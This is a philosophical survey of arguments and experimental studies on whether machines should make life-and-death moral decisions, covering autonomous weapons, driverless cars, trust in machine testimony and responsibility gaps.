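Purves and colleagues think that a machine's inability to act for the right reasons is a strong *pro tanto* reason against letting it decide who lives or dies. They think this reason could be outweighed if the machine were significantly better than human soldiers, so they do not argue for an absolute ban.

They illustrate this with landmines. An ordinary landmine kills whoever steps on it, whether a child or a soldier, while an autonomous one might be able to spare civilians. They accept that the autonomous mine faces an objection that the ordinary one does not, since it chooses whom to kill without the right reasons. But it might still be the better weapon overall if it killed fewer civilians.

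The concession makes their position much more believable, but it also means we can't use the position to choose between the soldier who picks 200 wrong targets and the weapon that picks 50. To choose, we need to know how much weight to give the reason, and they give no figure.

### Whether driverless cars are different

A driverless car may have to choose which of two people to hit, and like an autonomous weapon, it cannot make that choice for moral reasons. Purves and colleagues see two differences between cars and weapons. Cars are meant to carry people safely, not to kill them, and they rarely make lethal decisions, whereas weapons make them in normal use.

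Dombrovszki replies that a weapon in a just war also has a good purpose, which is to protect innocent people and bring peace sooner. He also thinks we should compare only how often cars and weapons kill people who are not legitimate targets, which makes the difference look small. But that comparison leaves out the killings in the soldier examples, where the racist and the sociopath kill only legitimate targets. If those examples show anything, they show that reasons matter in lawful killings too. Dombrovszki is right, though, that nobody has said how many lethal decisions a machine may make before the objection applies. The objection may be weaker when such decisions are rare, but it still counts.

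If the distinction fails, Purves and colleagues would accept that the objection applies to cars, and they even say it is plausible that no autonomous system could meet the standard. That conclusion would be hard to accept, given how many injuries driverless taxis seem to prevent. It may also be unnecessary, because a car protects people mainly by detecting them and braking in time. Most of its advantage therefore comes from making fewer empirical and practical mistakes, and it seldom has to decide whom to hit.

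Two of the three philosophers later tried to distinguish weapons from cars in a different way. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue that soldiers have a kind of contract with one another. Each gives up the right not to be attacked by other human beings, because human beings can understand the value of the life they are taking. A commander who sends a machine breaks this contract. Pedestrians have no such contract with drivers, so the argument does not apply to cars.

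It is not obvious that soldiers accept these terms, since they already face missiles and artillery fired by people who never see them. *Robots and respect* argues that if an autonomous weapon is only a means by which people kill, whether it disrespects the enemy depends on conventions about what respect requires. The paper still supports a prohibition, because conventions can matter a great deal. But conventions differ and change, so they are a less secure basis for an objection than its supporters might like.

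### Turning an action into mere behaviour

Semler has an objection that does not depend on the ethics of war. She imagines Camilla, an executive who has to dismiss one of two employees. There is a right answer, but finding it would take time she does not have, and her company allows her to delegate the decision. Camilla could toss a coin, ask her assistant manager or use an AI system.

The coin is clearly unacceptable because it is unreliable. But suppose that the assistant and the AI system would both reach the decision Camilla would have reached herself, and would offer the same justification. Semler argues that using the AI system would still be wrong, because a decision of this kind ought to be a moral action. The assistant's decision would be an action because it would come from his beliefs and intentions, while the system's output, like a gust of wind, would be mere behaviour.

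Suppose that Camilla uses the system, and it selects Fabiana to lose her job, which Fabiana believes is a mistake. If the assistant had chosen her, she could have said that he had wronged her and demanded an apology. She cannot do this with the system, because it can harm her but cannot wrong her. Fabiana can still complain that Camilla delegated the decision, but Semler thinks this is the wrong complaint, because Fabiana mainly objects to losing her job by mistake.

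An obvious reply is that Fabiana is better off if nobody wrongs her. Semler compares this with never making promises, which would prevent broken promises but lose us something valuable. Likewise, Semler thinks Fabiana's right to a fair decision becomes trivial if the decision can neither respect nor violate it.

Camilla loses something too. Semler imagines a world in which people hand nearly all their moral decisions to reliable machines. These people would get out of practice at moral judgement and miss a kind of contact with others that comes from making decisions about them and answering to them.

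Semler thinks some delegation is acceptable. An AI calendar may decide whose meeting comes first, because little is at stake for the people whose meetings it delays. Fabiana may also agree to let a machine decide, perhaps because all she cares about is being compensated if it makes a mistake, but Camilla cannot make that choice for her. Some tragic choices, in which every option is in some way wrong, may even be better left to a machine. Semler considers autonomous weapons a clear case for prohibition because their potential victims have so much at stake.

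But high stakes also make accuracy more important, and Semler sets this aside by assuming that the assistant and the system are equally accurate. If the machine is more accurate, her limit on high-stakes decisions will exclude it from the tasks where it would save the most people. A person who dies because of a human mistake cannot demand an apology, although their family can.

Consent is also complicated when strangers are at risk. A passenger can agree to ride in a driverless car, but the pedestrians it passes have not agreed to the risk it poses, though they have not agreed to the risk from human drivers either.

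The objection is strongest where making the decision is a large part of what one person owes another, as when an employer decides whom to dismiss. It is weaker for driving. A driver who brakes for a child does something good, but people who stop driving will lose little practice at moral judgement.

### Decisions that belong to one person

*Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) gives a more radical reason to keep some decisions away from machines. Robert Sparrow, who also argued that machines cannot be responsible because they cannot suffer punishment, borrows the philosopher Raimond Gaita's idea that ethics is personal in a way that science is not.

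He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. Intensive treatment would probably keep the father alive for another ten years, with a reduced quality of life. Without it, he would probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam doesn't know what to do, so he asks an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists. He does what it recommends and sleeps easily that night.

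Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out his mortgage payments, and Charles, who follows an engineer's advice about his car. Brian and Charles have behaved sensibly. Adam has the best expert advice available, but Sparrow thinks he has barely thought about his father. If Adam later believes the decision was wrong, he cannot console himself by saying he relied on a good app, because any remorse will be for his own decision.

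The difference is that anybody with the right skills can solve Brian's problem for him, whereas Adam's is a problem for Adam in particular. Sparrow still thinks moral questions have right answers, and that Adam's dilemma would make no sense otherwise. Other people can give Adam advice, but how seriously he should take it depends partly on the lives they have led. The same words may be profound from someone who has faced a similar choice and banal when printed on a tea towel. A machine has not led a life that could give its advice this authority, and Sparrow concludes that no amount of training on ethics texts will help.

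In Gogoshin's version of the story (*On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, 2023), Adam has an AI companion, Hal, which has observed him for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is too distressed to decide, time is running out, and nobody alive knows him better than Hal. He takes Hal's advice and accepts that he will have to live with the decision. This Adam is much harder to criticise. Gogoshin adds that a message on a tea towel can also make someone think seriously, even if they know nothing about who wrote it.

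She also points out that in everyday life, knowing the right thing to do is usually easier than doing it. People fail because they are selfish, impulsive or not paying attention, and a machine might not have these weaknesses. Remorse helps people behave better, but Gogoshin thinks a machine might be able to notice and act on what matters morally without being able to feel remorse.

The story of Hal is a good reply to the claim that machines cannot give useful moral advice. It gives less support to letting a machine decide in Adam's place, since the story seems acceptable largely because Adam still makes the decision. But many tasks on which lives depend are more like Charles's car than Adam's dilemma. If Sparrow is right, Adam should decide for himself whether his father's treatment continues, but it does not follow that anyone should work the ventilator by hand.

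### Jobs that may need a human being

Semler thinks that a machine without conscious experience could, in principle, be a full moral agent. She argues that even if engineers built one, we should still prefer people for some jobs.

In Semler's first example, Mel's car has broken down and she asks the mechanic to move her up the queue because she has a sick cat at home. The mechanic has to weigh her request against the other customers' interests. In the second, a military commander has to decide whether to send a soldier called Eleanor on a mission that might kill her. Semler thinks it matters whether Eleanor's commander is a person or an artificial moral agent, but not whether Mel's mechanic is one or the other.

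Mel only needs someone to fix her car and consider her request fairly. Eleanor's unit depends on mutual trust and solidarity, which a machine without feelings cannot share. We also expect a commander who sends someone to her death to feel the weight of the decision, and to feel terrible if it was wrong. An artificial commander could admit its mistake and change its methods, but it would not feel anything.

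Semler thinks jurors should be human for similar reasons. A jury is supposed to consist of the defendant's peers, who could one day be on trial themselves. Doctors are a mixed case. A machine might be fine for a single screening appointment, but a patient who needs years of treatment may want a doctor who can care about them.

She assumes throughout that the person and the machine are equally good at the job. Her cases are therefore about which to choose when neither is better, and Eleanor might choose differently if the artificial commander lost half as many soldiers as a human one.

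### The people who would otherwise die

The roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known defender of the view that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* explains that Arkin requires robots to behave better than the average human soldier, not perfectly. He relies mainly on a 2006 US Army survey from the Iraq War, in which troops admitted to war crimes, described others that nobody had reported, and often did not know what counted as a war crime. Robots do not get tired, bored or angry, so Arkin thinks they could do better.

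Heller (2023) thinks critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary human who sees accurately, thinks rationally and is immune to negative emotions. Real people fall far short of this, especially when they are in danger. Heller expects autonomous weapons to comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do, as sensors and AI improve. We should trust this prediction less than the record of a machine already in use.

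Soldiers also have a claim to protection. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues against a ban for now and draws on Bradley Strawser's Principle of Unnecessary Risk. Under this principle, roughly, someone who gives an order should not expose a subordinate to lethal risk when a safer method would achieve the same good result, other things being equal. Strawser is also one of the three philosophers who argued that machines cannot kill for the right reasons. He can consistently hold both views because he thinks each consideration can be outweighed.

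In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) doubt that unemotional killing is morally better, pointing out that systematic killing has a long association with some of the darkest episodes in history. If a government told its army to massacre civilians, some soldiers might refuse out of disgust, but a weapon without anger would also lack that disgust. This possible benefit of human soldiers would not show up in error rates from a lawful war, but it gives even someone who only cares about how many people die a reason to value moral agency.

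Victims care about motives to some extent, as P. F. Strawson's account of resentment suggests. The racist soldier's victims could reasonably complain about his hatred as well as being shot. But a machine has no contempt for anyone. When it replaces a conscientious person, people lose a stranger's goodwill, and most would probably give that up for a much better chance of staying alive.

The weapon and the soldier make different mistakes, so some of the weapon's 50 victims would have lived if the soldier had been in charge. We can't justify the weapon to those people by saying that they would have died anyway.

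Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, defend autonomous weapons without assuming that fewer deaths are always better. They care most about whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly. Suppose that a battle would kill ten soldiers and ten civilians, and that using robots would kill no soldiers but 15 civilians. The total would fall by five, but the robots would make soldiers safer by putting civilians at greater risk. If the robots lowered everyone's risk, even the people who were then killed would have had good reason beforehand to want them used.

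### How many deaths to keep a person in charge

We can use the example of the soldier and the weapon to compare these views in numbers. Keeping the soldier leads to 150 more deaths per 1,000 attacks, or 0.15 per attack. If the only benefit is that a being who understands moral reasons makes each decision, keeping the soldier is worthwhile only if each such decision is worth at least 0.15 of a life. Someone who keeps the soldier must therefore think that about seven of these decisions are worth at least one innocent person's life.

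Neither Purves and colleagues nor Semler propose an exchange rate, so the rates below are only illustrations.

| View | Most extra deaths it accepts in 1,000 attacks | Choice when the soldier causes 150 extra deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number of wrongful deaths matters | 0 | Weapon |
| A person should decide if both are equally accurate | 0 | Weapon |
| Fifty decisions made for the right reasons are worth one life | 20 | Weapon |
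| The weapon must at least halve the number of wrongful deaths | Just under 100 | Weapon |
| Six decisions made for the right reasons are worth one life | About 167 | Soldier |
| A machine must never make these decisions | All 200 | Soldier |

The calculation favors the soldier by assuming that he always acts for the right reasons. If he does so only 60% of the time, the 150 deaths are in exchange for 600 decisions made for the right reasons instead of 1,000, so each of those decisions has to be worth a quarter of a life.

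The views can also lead to different choices when error rates fall. Suppose the soldier's error rate fell to 2% and the weapon's to 0.5%, so that 1,000 decisions would lead to 20 wrongful deaths with the soldier and five with the weapon. Someone who thinks that having a soldier make fifty decisions is worth one life would now keep the soldier, because they would accept 20 extra deaths over 1,000 decisions and there would be only 15. Someone who asks only that the weapon halve the number of deaths would still choose the weapon.

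The same method better explains why driverless cars are easier to accept. Suppose human drivers in some city would kill 200 people and driverless cars would kill 50, and the cars would face only ten real choices about whom to hit. Keeping human drivers would again mean 150 more deaths, but it would put a moral agent in charge of just ten such choices. To justify those deaths, having a moral agent make each choice would have to be worth 15 lives.

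## Whether people can trust a machine with their lives

Passengers in a driverless taxi and people crossing the road in front of it depend on it for their lives, and hardly any of them can check its safety record themselves. If a person were driving, we would say they have to trust the driver, but it is less clear that anyone can trust the car.

### Trust and reliance

The usual distinction between trust and reliance comes from the philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). According to a well-known story, Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours could tell the time by it. Baier wrote that if Kant had slept in one day, he might have disappointed his neighbours, but he would not have let them down, because they were only relying on his habits and he owed them nothing. If a friend promises to wake you for a flight and deliberately doesn't, she has betrayed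 you, because you trusted her.

Baier thought that to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill. We let them look after something we care about, such as our health or our children, and leave them some discretion over how to do it, which gives them the chance to do harm. Other philosophers doubt this account. Richard Holton pointed out that a con man relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Katherine Hawley proposed that we trust people to do something when we believe they have a commitment to do it and rely on them to keep it.

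On either account, we can rely on present machines but not trust them. A driverless car has discretion over its passengers' safety, but it doesn't care about them and has promised them nothing. If it crashes, the company that runs it may have betrayed them, since the company did make promises. If Semler is right that a machine could understand moral reasons without feeling anything, a future machine might be able to make commitments, and then we could trust it in Hawley's sense. We still could not trust it in Baier's sense if goodwill involves feeling.

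Those who think reliance is enough argue that a driver's goodwill matters to passengers mainly because it makes him careful. Most patients, similarly, would prefer an indifferent surgeon with steady hands to a devoted one whose hands shake. Passengers look for goodwill partly because they can't measure how safely each driver drives. A fleet of identical cars that has covered hundreds of millions of miles has a safety record that can be measured, and if that record is good enough, goodwill adds little.

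The opposing argument is that a safety record covers only the conditions in which it was collected. A taxi driver who cares about his passenger will stop if she falls ill, even if nobody told him to. He may also admit that a road is too icy for him. We can rely on a machine only within limits that somebody has to discover and enforce. Waymo's cars, for example, had a good record on city streets but still drove into a construction closure on the freeway.

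The strength of the argument against relying on a machine depends on how often the unexpected happens. The argument is fairly weak for a machine doing a familiar job in a familiar place, because its long record already includes many surprises, but much stronger for one that has just moved to a new setting. In both cases, passengers still need to trust somebody, because they know about the record only through the company that published it and the people who checked it.

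### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that we depend on other people in a similar way whenever a machine tells us something. They start from the work of the philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats making a claim as a kind of action. Someone who says that a wire is copper also commits herself to the claims that it conducts electricity and isn't aluminium. Other people may ask her to defend what she said, and she should act as if it were true. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks into a room and says that the house is on fire without really meaning it, because the child has no idea that this is a reason to run.

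Their argument goes like this:

1. To claim something is to take responsibility for it.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines cannot claim anything, and what they tell us is not testimony.

Testimony here means someone's word, which others can accept as a reason to believe or do something. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's output is worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for it. They call this the testimony gap.

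"Worthless" seems too strong, as another of Brandom's examples shows. A trainer teaches a parrot to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot makes no claim, but anyone who knows how reliable it is can infer that something red is nearby. If I have tested the parrot myself, I have good evidence without anyone vouching for it. Sparrow and Flenady would say that I am then responsible for my own conclusion. But no one answers to me if that conclusion is wrong, which is a serious problem for patients and passengers, who can hardly ever test a machine themselves.

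The second premise depends on the arguments about whether machines can be moral agents, and the conclusion would not apply to a machine that could answer for its conduct. Sparrow and Flenady add that ChatGPT can report that red things are not green, but it can't stop at a red light or bear responsibility for failing to. A driverless car can do the first of these. *Asymmetric Communication*, which also draws on Brandom, argues that greater ability would make no difference, because a speaker can make a commitment only from a position in which other people can challenge the speaker, penalise it and withdraw its right to be believed. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

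Suppose software reports cancer on a patient's lung scan. If the radiologist sees the tumour too, she can tell the patient that he has cancer and defend the diagnosis herself. If she can't see it, she may still be able to tell him that the software has been right about nine in ten scans like his. That is a claim about the software, and the patient can ask how she knows it and whether the other patients were like him.

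Sparrow and Flenady don't think a radiologist always has to explain how the software works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has watched it over time and found it reliable. But if the diagnosis turns out to be wrong, "the machine said so" is at best an excuse for having believed it, not a justification. They also warn against holding people responsible for claims they could not vouch for, as a hospital would if it made the radiologist sign every report without giving her the time or means to assess it.

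A safety warning leaves no time to question it. When a collision alarm sounds on a ship's bridge at night, the officer should act at once, so somebody must have vouched for the alarm beforehand. Sparrow and Flenady think this is why people rarely notice the testimony gap. We believe we are relying on a machine when we are relying on the people who approved it.

An alarm's silence is a harder case, because a crew will naturally take it to mean that nothing is in the way, although nobody has told them so. Anyone who vouches for an alarm should therefore say what it tends to miss, as well as how often it is right when it sounds.

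### Judging machines that make life-and-death decisions

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reported a series of online experiments on how willing people are to let machines make such decisions. Most had about 240 participants from the United States and Canada. Each participant usually read about either a person or a machine making a decision, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that person or machine to make it.

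The table gives the average ratings and Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, a *d* of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Decision | Person | Machine | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| A drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.77 | 1.65 | 1.03 |
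| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| The same surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

Participants preferred the human decision-maker even when the operation succeeded, so their preference did not come only from assuming that the machine would make worse decisions. They also rated machines as less able to think and much less able to feel, and these ratings statistically explained part of the aversion to machine decisions. But when Bigman and Gray gave a medical computer an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, people did not find its decisions significantly more acceptable.

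In another experiment, 100 people said who should decide about the surgery. Only four chose the machine alone, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor with advice from the machine.

Raising a machine's success rate made people much more willing to choose it in one experiment but barely changed how acceptable they found it in another. In the first, 201 people chose between a doctor and a machine. Only 7% chose the machine when both had a success rate of 75%, but 72% chose it when its rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%. In the second, about 400 participants (after exclusions) each rated only one decision-maker, after learning that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. Raising the decision-maker's success rate from 75% to 95% had no significant effect on how acceptable people found either the doctor or the machine.

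This is probably because 95% means little to people until they can compare it with the alternative. Even in the direct comparison, 28% chose the doctor, whose decisions would turn out badly for 25 in every 100 patients, compared with five for the machine. Some may have thought a human decision was worth 20 more bad outcomes per 100 patients, and others may not have believed the figures. We cannot tell which from the experiment.

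Bigman and Gray did not test whether the aversion was specific to moral decisions. Their participants may have disliked machines making important decisions of any kind.

### Blame shared with a machine

Awad et al. (2020) studied how people assign blame after a crash. Participants read about a car that hit and killed a pedestrian. The car had two drivers, one in control and the other ready to take over. In some versions, the first driver was on course to hit the pedestrian and the second failed to step in, so both had made a mistake. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death.

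In an experiment with 786 participants, people blamed a human driver about 17 points more than a machine when both had made mistakes. Sharing control with a person also reduced the blame on the machine, from 68 points when machines filled both roles to 57 when the machine was the main driver and a person was the backup. When only one driver had made a mistake, that driver got most of the blame, with little difference between people and machines.

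Awad and Levine worry that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers when a driver is also at fault. The difference was about 11 points out of 100 in a study of 375 people who read realistic newspaper stories, but it shrank to 2.6 points when the researchers repeated the study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. We can't conclude much about what a jury would do from a difference that small.

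Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, used an example from Sparrow's paper on killer robots. A general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot instead bombs enemy soldiers who are surrendering. The researchers analysed answers from 103 people in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. About half read that the pilot was human, and the rest read that it was an AI system able to make its own decisions. The two groups thought the bombing was about equally wrong.

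Participants held the human pilot more responsible than the machine (*d* = 0.62 in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany). But they did not find it absurd to hold the machine morally responsible, although Sparrow had expected they would. The machine's average responsibility rating was above the middle of the seven-point scale in the United States and Germany, and close to the middle in Japan.

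They also held the general more responsible when he had sent the machine, with a *d* between 0.58 and 0.73 in the three countries. For the pilot and general taken together, an earlier draft by Kneer and Christen (2023) gives a difference of only 0.16, which was not statistically significant. People seem to have shifted responsibility from the pilot to the general without reducing the total. This is evidence against Kneer and Christen's claim that people partly excuse commanders who work with machines. People held the general less responsible only in comparison with a human pilot who drops the bomb himself.

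The experiment's participants answered questions about responsibility but not about punishment. Their answers are therefore only indirect evidence for what the philosopher John Danaher calls a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody for what a machine did but there is nobody they could fairly punish.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments confirm that many people dislike machines making moral decisions, but show that this depends on the decision and on who is judging. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reported eight experiments with 5,837 participants. People approved less of withdrawing life support, mostly from an unconscious patient, when an AI doctor made the decision. The difference remained when the AI only made a recommendation, which casts some doubt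 on the idea that people will accept machines as long as a human makes the final decision.

The difference disappeared when the doctor kept the patient on life support, and also for active euthanasia, such as giving a lethal injection at the patient's request. Laakasuo and colleagues think the patient's autonomy matters here. Perhaps people mind a machine less when the patient has already made the moral decision. They also found that doubts about the AI's competence and its ability to explain its decisions accounted for part of the aversion, and engineers may be able to address both.

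People similarly resist moral advice from machines. Myers and Everett ran four studies with 2,604 participants for *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*. University of Kent's *People’s trust in AI systems to make moral decisions* reports that people were more averse to advice from an AI than from a human, even when the advice was identical. People also expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian, meaning more willing to harm one person for a better overall result, and distrusted advisers who reasoned this way.

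In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) ran two experiments in which 5,639 participants faced a choice between a donation that would buy a mosquito net for one child and one that would buy vitamin A supplements for seven. Participants could make the choice themselves or delegate it, some to an AI and others to another participant. The researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten, except in a version where the choice was purely hypothetical.

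People delegated significantly more often when they could delegate to the AI. They also rated AI as better at moral decisions when they had the option of delegating to it, especially if the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people wanted to hand over the responsibility and adjusted their opinion of the AI to justify doing so. The participants knew very little about how the AI would choose, so they could believe it would choose well.

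Choosing a charity is much less stressful than choosing who gets a ventilator, so the result may not carry over to hospitals. But if it does, the doctors and officers who make painful decisions may be more eager than the people whose lives are at stake to hand those decisions to machines. Their eagerness would then be poor evidence that the machines decide well.

### Acceptance and justification

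These experiments help predict whether people will use a machine, which can affect how many lives it saves. A hypothetical screening programme that invites 10,000 people would save 20 lives if doctors read the scans and 25 if a machine did, assuming everyone came. If 30% of people stayed away because they disliked the machine, the programme would save only about 17 or 18, and the hospital would do better to keep the doctors until it could win people over. Bigman and Gray's results suggest that the hospital should publish the machine's success rate next to the doctors' rather than by itself.

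It is much harder to infer from people's attitudes whether the machine *ought* to be in charge. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose the better machine when they compared it directly with the doctor, but other participants gave it no significant credit for the same success rate when they judged it alone. Whether the machine should make the decision cannot depend on how the question was asked. The direct comparison is probably a better guide because it shows people what is at stake, but that reason for trusting one set of answers more than the other does not come from the answers themselves.

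People in three countries were willing to hold a machine morally responsible for a war crime, but this does not show that the machine could understand what it had done. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, argues that when a robot causes harm and no one is clearly to blame, the desire for retribution cannot justify punishing anyone. A family whose child died in such an accident might badly want someone punished, but an engineer who had taken every reasonable precaution would still be innocent.

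## Whether anyone is to blame when the machine causes harm

If a machine kills someone and nobody is to blame, though a person who did the same thing would be, that is unsettling even when nobody deserves punishment. Philosophers disagree about whether such responsibility gaps exist and whether they would be a reason not to use the machine.

### Machines that learn while they work

The term "responsibility gap" comes from the title of a 2004 paper by Matthias. He starts by noting that we usually hold a machine's user responsible for what happens if the machine works as its manufacturer said it would, and the manufacturer responsible if it doesn't. For example, if someone burns down their house with a candle, we blame them, but if the candle explodes, we blame the company that made it.

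Matthias thinks this rule depends on control. The user can decide what to do with the machine because they know how it will behave, either from the manual or, in the case of a candle, from common knowledge. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning while people use it. He imagines an office lift that adapts to traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. He also imagines a robot pet that learns to save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a small child.

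These mistakes need not be defects, because a lift that learns by trial and error has to try things that turn out badly in order to improve. Its manufacturer may be able to prove that it will do well on average, but Matthias thinks we cannot tell from an average who is responsible for a particular failure. He concludes that we must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that our traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

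Matthias is right that the manufacturer does not choose the lift's particular mistake, but it chooses to sell a lift that learns by making mistakes. Similarly, the manufacturer of a robot pet could limit the pet's speed. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, though he calls this "a different point". Much of the later debate is about whether this point is different.

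One of his examples also shows that we don't always mind if nobody is responsible. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars during a sandstorm, radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society just bears the cost.

### The weapon that bombs surrendering soldiers

It is much harder to accept that nobody is responsible when people die in a war. The surrendering soldiers in Kneer and Christen's experiment come from Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). In his version, an aircraft under the control of an AI system bombs them after they have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for a threat. It knows what it is doing and has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but Sparrow argues that here there is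 nobody to try:

1. A war can be just only if we can hold somebody responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We cannot fairly hold the programmers responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does.
3. We cannot fairly hold the commander responsible for it either.
4. We cannot hold the weapon itself responsible.
5. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

The programmers would be to blame if they had been careless. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, the army accepted that risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers did not predict or encourage. Sparrow thinks blaming them for these choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

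Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, because she knew the risk when she sent the weapon out. This works for artillery, where the officer who orders the firing is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepted the same answer for the weapons that existed in 2007. But a more autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the commander for choices she did not control. Sparrow also ruled out blaming the weapon itself, because nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer.

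Sparrow gives several reasons for the first premise. We owe even our enemies enough respect that somebody takes responsibility for the decision to kill them, and otherwise we treat them like vermin. Their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The laws of war would also lose much of their force if there were nobody to prosecute. Sparrow allows for accidents in which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that *typically* make it impossible to find a responsible person. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

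Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow expects armies to drop this requirement because combat will become too fast for people and enemies will attack the communications link. The problem can also arise when a person does make the decision. If a pilot fires because software has wrongly labelled an aircraft as hostile, the pilot may not be to blame, and we have to ask who is responsible for the label.

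The weakest part of the argument is Sparrow's assumption that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. This is not true of people. If a general orders a massacre and a soldier willingly carries it out, both are responsible, and neither is less responsible because of the other. Sparrow could fairly reply that the commander in his example, unlike the general, ordered nothing of the kind. But then the argument depends on what the commander controlled, and the weapon's autonomy matters only because it reduces her control.

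### The comparison with child soldiers

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers. Children can make decisions, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them. But children do not understand the moral significance of killing well enough to be responsible for it. He says nobody is responsible when child soldiers kill civilians.

Sparrow pictures a range with tools at one end and moral agents at the other. If a tool causes harm, any responsibility belongs to the person who used it. A moral agent is responsible for its own actions. In between are agents too independent for us to attribute their actions to whoever sent them, but not developed enough to be responsible themselves. Sparrow thinks machines could easily become that independent, but he finds it hard to imagine them becoming responsible for what they do.

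Simpson and Müller agree that children can create a responsibility gap. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in England abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen the killing, nobody was fully responsible for it. But Simpson and Müller think child soldiers are different, because adults gave them the weapons. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and made them fight, is plainly responsible for the people they killed. Even when a task is acceptable, giving it to someone who isn't competent is negligent, as it would be to let a learner drive alone.

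An army that sends child soldiers or bad weapons into battle can be blamed for negligence. But suppose the army has tested a weapon thoroughly, and the weapon attacks the wrong people less often than soldiers do. Sending it into battle may not be negligent, in which case nobody can be blamed for negligence when it kills someone it should not have. If autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap, better weapons are more likely to create it than worse ones.

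### What counts as a gap

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, offers a precise definition. He calls something a "merely minimal agent" if it can form beliefs, decide and act, but cannot be responsible for what it does. There is a responsibility gap if and only if:

1. a merely minimal agent does something
2. nobody is responsible for it
3. if a human being had done it, that person would have been responsible.

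He applies this to a variation on Sparrow's case in which an officer orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone misidentifies some surrendering soldiers as legitimate targets and bombs them.

If the drone has something that works as beliefs and decisions, it meets the first condition. Whether the case meets the third depends on the details. A human pilot who ignored an obvious white flag would be responsible, but a careful pilot who could not see the flag through smoke might have a good excuse. In that case, there would be no responsibility gap, because a human pilot would not have been to blame.

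The second condition is disputed, because the officer may be responsible. According to Himmelreich, she controls an outcome if, even in slightly different circumstances, it would happen when she gave the order and would not happen when she didn't. By this standard, she controls whether there is a drone in the region that might bomb the wrong people, and is therefore responsible for that risk. She does not control whether the drone bombs these particular soldiers, since with a small change in the weather it might have attacked somebody else or nobody.

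To show that this is enough for responsibility, Himmelreich imagines a killer with two captives and a machine that will kill one of them at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but is obviously responsible for the death.

Unlike the officer, this killer wants somebody to die, so Himmelreich adds a case in which the person in charge means well. The head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is risky, and the climber and one ranger die. She may have made the right decision, but she still has to explain it, and perhaps apologise. Himmelreich would say she is answerable even if she is not blameworthy. Whether she is also to blame depends on things like how much she knew and whether she was reckless.

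The same applies to the officer Himmelreich identifies. The officer must justify sending the drone, but if sending it was a reasonable risk, there may still be nobody to blame for the soldiers' deaths.

Himmelreich also notices that his definition of a responsibility gap covers animals. When a wolf kills a hiker, an agent that cannot be responsible has done something for which a person would be responsible. Few people think this shows a defect in morality, and the example makes Himmelreich doubt that responsibility gaps are bad in themselves. The wolf differs from a drone in an important way, because nobody sent it. But that difference suggests that we are troubled by the decision to send the drone, which somebody made.

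### Blaming the people who use the weapon

Some philosophers deny that anything lies between a tool and a responsible agent. Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that a weapon cannot coherently be thought to make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. Young children seem to be a counterexample, since they make decisions without being fully responsible for them. Robillard's view is more convincing for weapons that don't make their own decisions even in the sense that a child does. People must be responsible for what such weapons do, and Himmelreich lists Robillard and Schulzke among those who think several people may share that responsibility.

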